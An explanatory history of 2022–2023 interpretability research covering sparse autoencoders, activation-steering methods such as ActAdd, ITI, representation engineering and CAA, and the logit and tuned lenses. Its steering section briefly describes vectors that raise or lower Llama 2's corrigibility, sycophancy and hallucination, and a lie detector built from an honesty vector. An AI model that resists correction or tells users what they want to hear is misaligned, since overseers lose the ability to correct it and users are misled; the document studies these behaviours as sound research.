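A small calculation shows why training can favour a neuron that responds to two features. Suppose that four features, A, B, C and D, are equally likely and never occur together, that each predicts a different next token, and that the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens,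 for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, about 0.69.

The Anthropic team also preferred SAEs to classical dictionary learning, partly because SAEs can handle billions of activations and partly because the team worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder does much the same computation as an MLP, so it should find only features that the model could find. In May, Anthropic had proposed an information measure for choosing the dictionary size, but on real data a low total didn't generally go with interpretable features. The team instead inspected features and looked at reconstruction error and how often features were active.

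Bricken and colleagues chose four features with an obvious test and examined them closely. One is active on Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the team held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model wrote Arabic script. Nobody looking at neurons would have found the feature, because the neuron whose activity resembled it most was active on a mixture of non-English languages, with very little Arabic.

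To find out whether ordinary features were as clear as these four, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Many neurons appear to have one meaning at their strongest activations but have several at weaker ones, so the team divided each feature's or neuron's range of activity into intervals, which Jermyn rated separately. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't even guess at a meaning for a typical neuron. The exact figures deserve little weight with one rater and a sample of that size, but the gap is very large.

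Two automated tests using Anthropic's model Claude produced the same ranking. The first followed OpenAI's method, except that the examples came from the whole range of activity. In the second, Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged whether that feature or neuron would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages leave out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were dead or almost never active.

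The dictionary of 4,096 features captured most of what the layer does. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 21% as much as removing the MLP altogether. With 131,072 features, the figure was 5.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into such percentages because they expected each further gain to need many more features.

An SAE is trained only on activations, so its features could in principle reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. The team checked this by randomly shuffling the trained model's weights and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of that SAE's features were active on a single token, and most of the rest made no sense. Removing features from the intact model also changed its predictions in the expected ways.

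The second one-layer model had the same design and training text as the first but different random starting values. For each feature in the first model, the team found the feature in the second whose activity was most strongly correlated with it over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features probably benefited somewhat from having more candidates for a match, 4,096 compared with 512 for neurons, although chance alone produces only tiny correlations over so many tokens.

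Larger dictionaries divided features into more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had one feature in the dictionary of 512. In the dictionary of 4,096 it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

### What the two papers support together

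Anthropic used a one-layer model, in which features affect the output almost linearly and so are more likely to be directions. Bricken and colleagues accepted that their findings might therefore not carry over to deeper models, but cited Cunningham and colleagues' results on deeper transformers as a reason to think they would. Cunningham and colleagues had less success with the MLP, where Anthropic succeeded with more data, separate weights and restarts for dead entries. Anthropic didn't test these three changes one by one, so we can't tell which mattered most.

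The two groups' dictionaries also contained similar features. Bricken and colleagues compared theirs with those that Logan Smith had reported earlier in 2023, as part of the open project, from the residual stream of a six-layer model. Both had a feature for German, features for words in title case, and many that were each active on a single token. This agreement is broader than Anthropic could get by comparing two copies of one design, but it is less exact, because the team matched the features by their descriptions without measuring a correlation. Both groups' models were also trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, which may explain some of the resemblance.

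Both teams found reasons to doubt that a model has one correct dictionary. In 2022, Conjecture had hoped to find the right size from a sudden change in the loss or in the number of dead entries. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, they saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend that would mark a best setting. Feature splitting is a possible reason. A small dictionary may hold coarse versions of the features in a large one, and the number of features would then depend on how finely one wants to describe the model.

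The agreement is weaker evidence on other points. Both teams minimised the same kind of loss, so they would share any error it causes, such as features that are really combinations of simpler ones. Both also used versions of OpenAI's test, in which a language model judges the descriptions. The human ratings partly check this, but only for Anthropic's features. Neither team compared the usefulness of its features with that of simpler methods on a practical task. SAEs did badly in comparisons of that kind in early 2025.

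### Nanda's replication and the question of tied weights

Anthropic published the paper with invited comments from several outside researchers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also repeated the main experiment with his own code. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) used a public one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. He trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens, which took about twelve hours on a single graphics processor.

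He concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. Six of the first eight features he looked at seemed interpretable, not counting those that were almost never active. Replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstruction preserved 92% of the layer's contribution to the loss. Replacing them with their average preserved 25%, so figures on this scale look better than they are. He was surprised that about 92% of the features were spread over many neurons and only 4% belonged mostly to one.

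About 60% of the features in Nanda's SAEs were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, whereas 11% of those in Anthropic's main dictionary were dead or extremely rare. Nearly all of Nanda's rare features had the same encoder direction, which he couldn't interpret. A second SAE with a different random start found the same direction, and when he prevented an SAE from using it, another cluster formed around a new direction. A reader suggested that the features were slowly dying, and that if training pushes useless features to be active as rarely as possible, they may all converge on whichever direction achieves that. Anthropic published a research note on dying features in February 2024.

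The September paper used tied weights, which forced each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be the same. Nanda let them differ, and his most relevant result for comparing the two papers is that their median cosine similarity, excluding the rare features, was only 0.5.

There is a good reason for a feature's encoder and dictionary directions to differ when features overlap. Suppose two features have dictionary directions d₁ and d₂ at an angle θ. An encoder that projects onto d₁ also picks up a fraction cos θ of the second feature whenever that feature is active. Projecting onto a direction at right angles to d₂ avoids this. In the plane of the two features, that direction has a cosine similarity of sin θ with d₁, which is 0.87 for features 60 degrees apart and 0.5 for features 30 degrees apart. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that the encoder directions of their three base64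 features pointed further apart than the dictionary directions.

Cunningham and colleagues had tied the weights because they expected the encoder and decoder directions to be the same or very similar, and because tying halved the memory the SAE needed and left no doubt about which direction to call the feature. Nanda's figure of 0.5 counts against the first reason. But it comes from MLP activations, and Cunningham and colleagues had noticed that tied weights did some harm there but none on the residual stream. The figure is therefore good evidence for separate weights in an MLP but only weak evidence about the residual stream. Nanda also reported that, because of a bug, he hadn't kept the dictionary directions at length one, which may have affected his other results.

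Two of the September paper's co-authors disagreed about tied weights in the comments on the comparison post. Aidan Ewart doubted one argument for them and pointed out that separate weights allow an SAE to subtract one feature's interference from another. The other co-author thought that tied weights made the effect of removing a feature easier to understand, and that existing measures of interpretability were too coarse to settle the question.

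### Are activations sparse at all?

Both papers assumed that a model's activations are sums of a few features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) tested that assumption in the same month. It used classical sparse coding, so its results don't depend on how well an SAE's encoder works.

Counting the nonzero coefficients was a poor measure of sparsity because it counts a tiny coefficient the same as a large one. Deng and colleagues instead divided the average sum of the coefficients by the average size of the largest one. If an activation has coefficients of 2, 2, 2 and 0.01, the count is 4 but the ratio is 3.005. They also used a version that adds a penalty for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. On artificial data with a known number of active features, both measures were close to the true number up to about 20, then levelled off.

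They then applied the measures to several families of language models. The token embeddings were much sparser than random data drawn from a normal distribution. In four versions of BERT, an older model from Google, every layer was sparse, and the sparsest layers were at the start and end of the network.

This supports the assumption behind both SAE papers, but the measures become unreliable if a model has far more features than dimensions, because even perfectly sparse data then begins to look like a normal distribution. Superposition would also be most severe in that case. And even if a sparse description of the activations exists, its parts may not be the units that the model computes with. Deng and colleagues cited the September paper, but not Anthropic's, among the work they were building on.

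### Credit and contact

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described the open project as a "parallel investigation by our colleagues" and welcomed how many of its findings matched their own. They wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for concentrating on dictionary learning, and on SAEs in particular, when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches. They thanked Cunningham, Ewart, Huben and Logan Smith (listed in the September paper as Logan Riggs) for detailed comments, which covers all five of that paper's authors except Sharkey. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Jermyn, who had rated Anthropic's features, for feedback on earlier versions of their paper.

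So members of each team had commented on the other's work. According to the comparison post, both teams were nevertheless "pleasantly surprised" to find the other working on similar lines. That may be true of the people who joined in 2023, but Sharkey's team and Anthropic had been in touch since December 2022. The post also does not make clear how directly Conjecture's report inspired Anthropic's work. According to the contributions statement in Anthropic's paper, Bricken first implemented SAEs there and argued for them. He had read Conjecture's report before its release but had also published his own work on autoencoders, so either could have given him the idea.

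The experiments themselves look independent. The two papers have no author in common, and Anthropic's staff built their own training code, while the public code came from the other group. The papers appeared nineteen days apart, which was far too short a time to run Anthropic's study in response. There is also no sign of a coordinated release, since Anthropic cited the September paper but that paper doesn't cite Anthropic's.

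One reader of the comparison post called the pair a case of multiple discovery, and took it as a sign that many teams were racing for easy results and that no single team was essential. Neither group was essential for showing that the method worked on real models. Both did so within a year of Conjecture publishing it, and either would have done so without the other. But both had started from the same two publications, so their success is little evidence of whether anyone else would have proposed the method if Conjecture and Anthropic had not. The groups soon overlapped, and by August 2024 Cunningham was a co-author of an Anthropic research note on how to measure the interpretability of SAE features.

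## May 2022 to December 2023: activation steering and representation engineering

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations, and researchers then try to work out what each direction means. Activation steering starts from the other end. Researchers choose a behaviour, such as telling the truth, look for a vector that corresponds to it, and add that vector to the model's activations while the model runs. They don't retrain the model. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, write the operation as

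h̃ = h + αv

where h is the activation at some layer and token, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength.

Five works published between May 2022 and December 2023 used this operation but obtained v in different ways. Two of them came out in consecutive months of 2023, from teams that shared no authors.

### Adding a difference vector

Most of the methods make v by subtracting one activation from another. In a hypothetical layer with only two numbers per token, the first might track how warm the text is and the second how formal. If a warm prompt produces the activation (3, 2) and a cold prompt produces (1, 1), then v is (2, 1). If a third, colder prompt produces (−1, 3), adding v once gives (1, 4), which is warmer but also more formal, because the first two prompts also differed in formality.

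Suppose a second pair of prompts differs by (2, −1). The average of the two differences is (2, 0), which changes only the warmth.

| Strength α | One pair, v = (2, 1) | Average of two pairs, v = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−3, 2) | (−3, 3) |
| 0 | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| 1 | (1, 4) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (3, 5) | (3, 3) |

A negative strength makes the text colder. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, unwanted differences rarely cancel so completely. Very large strengths also damage the text, probably because they produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training.

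### From optimised vectors to a single pair of prompts

The term "steering vector" comes from work on GPT-2 small in May 2022. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether adding one vector could make the model write a chosen sentence word for word. They started with a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent, leaving the model itself unchanged, to make the sentence x as probable as possible:

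ẑ = argmax_z Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t, z)

They tested this on sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. They scored the results with BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words and gives 100 for a perfect match. At the sixth of the model's twelve layers, adding the vector at every token gave a score of 100, and adding it only at the first token gave 99.8. Adding it to the token embeddings gave 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7.

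A vector that reproduces one sentence is little use for changing a model's general behaviour, but Subramani and colleagues also subtracted the average vector for 100 negative reviews from the average for 100 positive ones. They multiplied the difference by a strength λ and added it to the vector for a new sentence. At λ = 2, a negative review that called the desserts bland became one that called them tasty. Going from positive to negative was less reliable. At λ = 1.5, a sentence praising the taste of the food turned into repetitions of "bitter taste". The 2022 work already used the difference of two averages, as later papers did, but it needed a separate round of gradient descent for every new sentence.

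In May 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues described a method for steering models without optimisation in a forum post. They released a paper on it that August, now titled *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The post announcing the paper, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models without Optimization*, described it as a full write-up of the earlier work with a few systematic tests added.

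Activation Addition, or ActAdd, needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each, subtracts the activations at one layer, and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer:

h ← h + c(h₊ − h₋)

A prompt has several tokens, so the difference is a short sequence of vectors, one for each position. ActAdd adds them starting from the first token of the user's prompt and adds nothing at later positions. The researcher chooses the layer and the strength c by trial and error.

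Given the opening "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, continued with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Turner and colleagues said they had tried various pairs of prompts and printed the best of three completions for each, so these examples don't show what the method usually does.

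Their measured results are better evidence. A vector for the topic of weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer, with almost no effect on the model's answers to factual questions. The current version of the paper also has experiments on toxic text. Steering OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text less fluent. Some of these experiments use LLaMA-3, which came out in 2024, so they can't have been in the August 2023 version.

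### Truthful attention heads

In June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard published *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method for making models more truthful. They started from evidence that models sometimes have the correct answer available internally but give a wrong one. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Each head produces a short list of numbers, which the model converts into a vector and adds to the residual stream.

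Their method, known as ITI, works as follows:

1. Run the model on questions with true and false answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true.
3. Select the K heads whose probes are most accurate.
4. For each selected head, find the direction θ from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. Measure the standard deviation σ of the outputs along it.
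5. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every token.

In a formula, with x_l as the residual stream at layer l and the matrices P_h and Q_h converting between it and the smaller space of head h, the attention part becomes

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h(Att_h(P_h x_l) + ασ_hθ_h)

with θ_h set to zero for heads that the researchers didn't select. Because Q_h is only a matrix, the added terms come to the same vector, αΣ_h Q_hσ_hθ_h, whatever the input. ITI therefore ends up adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, much as ActAdd does, though at several layers and at every token. Li and colleagues pointed out that one can build this vector into the model's biases permanently.

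The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The main score is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative. A model that answers "I have no comment" to every question is perfectly truthful but scores zero. ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. These figures are the combined score, although they are labeled as truthfulness in the paper's abstract. The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%.

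The gain was smaller on the original LLaMA-7B when the team used only 5% of the questions to find the directions and tune the method. ITI raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5% and doing both raised it to 51.4%. On the multiple-choice version, ITI barely helped LLaMA-7B, raising accuracy from 25.7% to 25.9%. The directions found on TruthfulQA also transferred somewhat to other benchmarks. For example, they raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 46.6% to 51.3%.

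### Many pairs in place of one

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, published a broader set of techniques in October 2023. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and several universities. To find a vector for honesty, they instructed a model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in a matching one, and recorded the activations A⁺ and A⁻. They repeated this for many pairs and took as their "reading vector" the first principal component of

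(−1)^i (A⁺_i − A⁻_i)

where i numbers the pairs, so that every second difference has its sign reversed.

PCA begins by subtracting the average of the data, so without the reversal it would remove the average difference, which is what we want to find. In the example above, subtracting the average (2, 0) from (2, 1) and (2, −1) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and PCA would return formality. Reversing the second difference changes the data to (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Subtracting their average, (0, 1), leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and PCA returns warmth.

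A principal component gives only a line, so the researcher still has to decide which way along it is "more honest" and how strongly to push. Zou and colleagues used the vector v in three ways:

- adding or subtracting it: R ± v
- strengthening whatever is already present along it: R + sign(Rᵀv)v
- removing that component: R − (Rᵀv/‖v‖²)v

If the activation is (−1, 3) and v = (1, 0), adding v gives (0, 3). Strengthening the activation's component along v gives (−2, 3), because that component is already negative, on the cold side. Removing the component also gives (0, 3), but only because the component happens to be −1 in this example.

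They also proposed a "contrast vector", which they computed separately for each question by running the model on it with two opposing instructions. A third technique, LoRRA, trained a small set of extra weights to imitate the effect of the vectors.

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), published in December 2023, is the simplest way of using many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave a model multiple-choice questions about its own behaviour, with an answer letter already filled in. One question asks whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The two prompts in a pair are identical apart from the final letter, and v is the average difference between the activations a_L at that letter in layer L:

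v = (1/|D|) Σ_D [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)]

Here D is the set of questions, p the text of a question, c₊ the letter that shows the behaviour and c₋ the letter that shows its opposite. The team scaled the vectors for different behaviours to a standard length, multiplied them by a chosen strength and added them at every token after the user's prompt. The first author later changed her surname, and the conference record lists the paper under Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues.

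The main tests covered seven behaviours, with 50 new questions for each. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 0.57 for corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or change it) without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with the vector subtracted. For hallucination, the corresponding scores were 0.54, 0.78 and 0.42. But for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, adding the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60.

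Panickssery and colleagues compared the vectors with system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. The vector alone had the larger effect on four behaviours, and the prompt alone on three. Using both usually had a larger effect than using either alone. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that better prompts might exist. In 2025, researchers compared steering with prompting more thoroughly, using the benchmark AxBench.

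| Method | Date | Source of the vector | Where it is added | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised vectors | May 2022 | gradient descent for one sentence; averages for sentiment | one or more layers, at the first or every token | λ, for sentiment |
| ActAdd | May 2023 (post), August 2023 (paper) | difference between two prompts | one layer, at the first few tokens | c, by trial |
| ITI | June 2023 | difference of averages in heads chosen by probes | selected heads, at every token | α standard deviations |
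| Reading vector | October 2023 | first principal component of many differences | several layers | a coefficient |
| CAA | December 2023 | average of many differences | one layer, at every token after the prompt | a multiplier |

### The only direct comparison

Of the four groups that published in 2023, only Zou and colleagues ran another group's method alongside their own. They tested both methods on the hardest multiple-choice task in TruthfulQA, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. To keep the benchmark's questions out of the reading vectors, they built the vectors from an unrelated set of instructions.

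| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of ActAdd | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The ActAdd and reading vector rows are the most comparable, and their scores differ by less than half a percentage point on the smaller model. The large gains came from the contrast vector, which takes more than three times as much computation when the model answers, and from LoRRA, which involves training. The ActAdd figures are for a variant that uses only the activations at the last token of each prompt. Zou and colleagues reported that this variant did better than the original.

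The table omits ITI, although Li and colleagues had also used TruthfulQA. Their published multiple-choice results aren't comparable with those in the table, because they come from different models and rely on labelled questions from TruthfulQA itself. Turner and colleagues described how their work differed from the other two but tested it only against other kinds of method, such as ones that change how the model chooses its next word. Panickssery and colleagues also discussed how CAA differed from the earlier steering methods without testing them against each other.

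Two of the teams independently compared steering along a trained classifier's direction with steering along the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples. Li and colleagues used a probe whose weights define the direction that best separates true answers from false ones. On LLaMA-7B, steering along this direction got a combined score of 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference between the averages and 31.2% for a random direction. Zou and colleagues found something similar for a model's representation of how desirable a situation is. The classifier's direction was the most accurate for telling good situations from bad, but adding it hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference between the averages did best over their tests as a whole.

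One possible reason is that a direction can separate two groups well just because activations vary little along it, even if later layers make little use of it. The two results support each other better than two similar demonstrations of steering would, because they involve different concepts and models and separately written code. CAA, the last of the five methods, used the difference of averages from the start.

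### Two names for overlapping work

Turner and colleagues coined "activation engineering" in their forum post of May 2023, presenting it as a complement to prompt engineering. In their paper, they define it as changing activations while a model runs to control its output. They also apply the term to older work, including the optimised vectors of 2022 and the Plug-and-Play Language Model, a 2019 system that used a separate classifier to adjust activations. Li and colleagues used a third term, "activation editing", for the category that includes ITI.

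In October 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced the name "representation engineering" for an approach to making AI systems transparent by studying patterns of activity across the whole network. They contrasted it with work on neurons and circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a task), which aims to build up an explanation from small parts. They borrowed this contrast from a debate in neuroscience over whether to explain thinking through connections between cells or through the activity of large populations of cells.

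Representation engineering has two parts, reading and control, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) also defines it this way. Reading means locating a concept in the activations, which researchers can do without changing the model's output. For example, Zou and colleagues built a simple lie detector from their honesty vector. Control includes both steering and LoRRA, which changes the model's weights. Activation engineering is narrower because it covers only changing activations to influence the output.

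Zou and colleagues knew the earlier name, "activation engineering", and gave reasons for not adopting it. They described activation engineering as applying vectors to "frozen models", whose weights stay fixed, and said they aimed to learn from both reading and controlling representations and to introduce methods that tune them.

The distinction didn't last. Both names cover adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, which is the part most later researchers took up. Panickssery and colleagues refer to a single set of techniques "known as 'activation engineering' or 'representation engineering'". Others write "activation steering", or name the vector after its purpose, as with function vectors, task vectors and persona vectors. Searching for only one of these names will miss much of the literature.

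### Who cited whom

Each of the four papers from 2023 has a later revision, dated between June 2024 and March 2025, so a citation in the revised text doesn't prove that the authors knew about the other work when they first published. Turner and colleagues, for instance, first published in August, but in their revision they discuss the October paper on representation engineering.

The revised papers give the same order of events but describe the relationship between Li's and Turner's work differently. Li and colleagues cite Turner's forum post and the optimised vectors of 2022, and call both "previous work". Turner and colleagues write that Li's team developed a similar method "independently", and elsewhere call it "contemporaneous". They say that the work of Zou and colleagues "followed" theirs. They are inconsistent about a paper on a related method, in-context vectors, which they describe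 as following theirs in one place and as contemporaneous in another.

Zou and colleagues cite both earlier teams, describing ActAdd as the culmination of a series of blog posts and saying that Li's team edited activations to make a model's answers more truthful. They present their own methods as improvements on this line of work. They also cite three 2023 pieces by Rimsky, later the first author of the CAA paper, as using approaches similar to ActAdd. Two of these pieces were online by 13 October, about two months before the CAA paper.

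The CAA paper is the most open about its overlap with the others. Panickssery and colleagues state that ITI extracts its vectors in the same way as CAA and that Zou's team had also tested this method. Their listed contributions are a question format that makes paired prompts differ by only one token, a wider range of behaviours, and comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. They also criticise ActAdd for working inconsistently across behaviours and being sensitive to the choice of prompts. Turner was a co-author, so this was partly a criticism of his own earlier method.

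### How independent were the teams?

All the teams had common sources. Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from the 2022 paper, which Li's team also cited. Both teams traced the idea of altering activations to the Plug-and-Play Language Model. They also shared the general idea that models represent concepts as directions. Turner and colleagues credited their version to *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that prompted the work on sparse autoencoders. Martin Wattenberg, the Harvard co-author of that paper, was also the last author of the ITI paper.

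In their acknowledgements, Li and colleagues thank Chris Olah of Anthropic and Neel Nanda for discussions, and Turner and colleagues thank the same two people for comments on a draft. Neither team thanks a member of the other. Olah and Nanda could therefore have known about both projects, but nothing in the papers suggests that they passed ideas between the teams.

The ActAdd, ITI and representation engineering papers have no authors in common, and each team released its own code. Turner worked on both ActAdd and CAA, and Julian Schulz, another CAA author, had commented on a draft of the ActAdd work. There is no sign that any of the teams coordinated their releases.

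ActAdd and ITI are the only pair that clearly count as a simultaneous discovery. The forum post came out first, but only by a month, which is very little time to train probes on every attention head, run fine-tuning for comparison and have people check the answers. The Harvard group also had its own route to the method, since Li and Wattenberg had earlier altered the activations of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello to change which moves it made. Turner's team also called ITI independent, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought ITI derived from its post.

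The October paper on representation engineering was partly independent. It drew on and acknowledged the earlier work, but its principal components, reading experiments and contrast vectors went beyond it. CAA continued ActAdd and shared one of its researchers. It replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds, a change the other two groups had already made in different forms. The five works are therefore one line of research with one close coincidence, rather than five independent discoveries of steering.

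### When steering vectors fail

Later studies looked more closely at how dependable the vectors are. Ye and colleagues varied the text and token positions from which they collected activations, but added the vectors in the same way each time. They tested three models from different developers on tasks such as making a model mention a particular thing or write in a particular style. Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average when they took activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, compared with 20% when they averaged activations over answers that displayed it. Both figures are best cases, because the researchers kept the highest score over many layers and strengths.

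They concluded that the most useful activations come from just before a model produces a behaviour, not from text in which it has already done so. This may help explain why CAA works. It takes activations at an answer letter, and Panickssery and colleagues found that a model typically goes on to justify whichever letter it is given.

Averages can also hide failures on individual inputs. Work from 2024 had found that CAA vectors have little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that some behaviours hardly respond to steering. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which appeared as a preprint in February 2026, Braun (2025) studied what distinguishes the behaviours that respond. He tested CAA on 36 sets of two-choice questions with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

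Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs of prompts pointed in similar directions. In the two-dimensional example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. The differences (2, 3) and (2, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with it. CAA would produce the same vector from both sets, so a researcher can't tell from the vector alone that the second set is less consistent. Braun also found steering more reliable when activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction. Both measurements use only the training examples, so a researcher can make them before steering.

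Rewording the prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that they gave vectors pointing in different directions but with similar overall performance. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. He concluded that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The evidence is a correlation in one model, and inconsistent questions in some of the sets could produce a similar pattern. If he is right, though, the failures come from an assumption that ActAdd, ITI, the reading vectors and CAA share. All of them add the same vector whatever the input, so the success of one was not independent evidence for that assumption in the others.

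## March and October 2023: matching papers from university groups days apart

The two teams behind the sparse autoencoder papers had commented on each other's work before either published. Two other pairs of papers from 2023 show no such contact. In March, two groups each trained a simple map that reads a model's prediction from its middle layers. In October, two groups each found that a model condenses the examples in a prompt into a vector, and that this vector alone can make the model do the task. University researchers worked on all four papers, but only one came from a university alone.

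### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a transformer multiplies its final activation by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, from which the model computes the probabilities. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to activations from earlier layers of GPT-2 and described the results on LessWrong. The predictions obtained with this method, called the logit lens, moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from one layer to the next.

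Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final activation is the activation at layer ℓ plus all the later updates. The logit lens leaves those updates out:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) · W_U

Here W_U is the unembedding and LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies before it.

The shortcut fails if later layers rearrange the activation. Suppose a model has two numbers per token, and the unembedding takes the first as the score for "hot" and the second as the score for "cold". A middle layer produces (1, 3). The later layers usually swap the two numbers and add 1 to the first, so the final activation is (4, 1) and the model answers "hot". The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to (1, 3), so it gives "cold".

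*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) documented failures of this kind in real models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the logit lens's top prediction was often the token the model had been given. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. Nostalgebraist had already reported the GPT-Neo problem in 2021 and tried to fix it by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation, which only partly worked.

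### Two learned maps

Both groups put a trained map between the activation and the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues came from EleutherAI and FAR AI, two non-profit research organisations, and from Boston University, the University of Toronto and Berkeley. Their "tuned lens" has a matrix A and a constant b for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

In the example, A would swap the two numbers and b would be (1, 0). The team left the language model unchanged and adjusted A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones.

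Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used linear regression instead. The team, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Google Research, recorded activations at a layer ℓ and a later layer ℓ′ and looked for the matrix that minimises

Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_ℓ′‖²

If ℓ′ is the last layer, the unembedding turns the result into a prediction. The map has no constant term, so it could learn the swap in the example but couldn't add 1 for every input.

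Regression penalises errors in every entry of the later activation, including entries that hardly affect the prediction, while training the tuned lens penalises only errors in the prediction. But regression can map between any two layers and needs very little data.

| | Tuned lens | *Jump to Conclusions* |
|---|---|---|
| Map | matrix and constant | matrix only |
| Training target | the model's final probabilities | the activation at a later layer |
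| Training data | about 66 million tokens | one token from each of 9,000 sentences |
| Main language models | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, OPT, Pythia, BLOOM | GPT-2, BERT |

### What the maps recover

Yom Din and colleagues compared their map with the logit lens, which reads the activation directly. They measured how often the top prediction from an intermediate layer matched the model's final prediction. In the 48-layer GPT-2, their map beat the logit lens by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th. Even in early layers, it matched the final prediction 28–45% of the time. In the first ten layers of a 24-layer BERT, the logit lens almost never matched the model's final prediction.

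They also had a person judge whether BERT's predictions fitted the sentence grammatically. About 85% of the map's top five predictions did, compared with 53% for the direct reading. The test is lenient, as one of their examples shows. In a sentence about when a man had shoulder surgery, BERT's final guesses for the missing word were months. From layer 12 the map gave years, such as 2009. From layer 4 it gave "time", "it" and "her", common words that give little indication of BERT's final answer.

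A lens can score well by guessing such words. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a forum post about a newer lens, describes an apparent success that turned out to consist of commas, spaces and other filler. Even at its best setting, the newer lens was roughly a hundred times worse than the logit lens on the post's measure of rank.

Belrose and colleagues had a better safeguard against this. They found the directions in the activations that most affected the tuned lens's output, then erased each one from the language model's own activations. At one layer of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens was relying on much the same information as the model. Its predictions were also closer to the correct next token than the logit lens's in every model family they tried, including those where the logit lens had failed.

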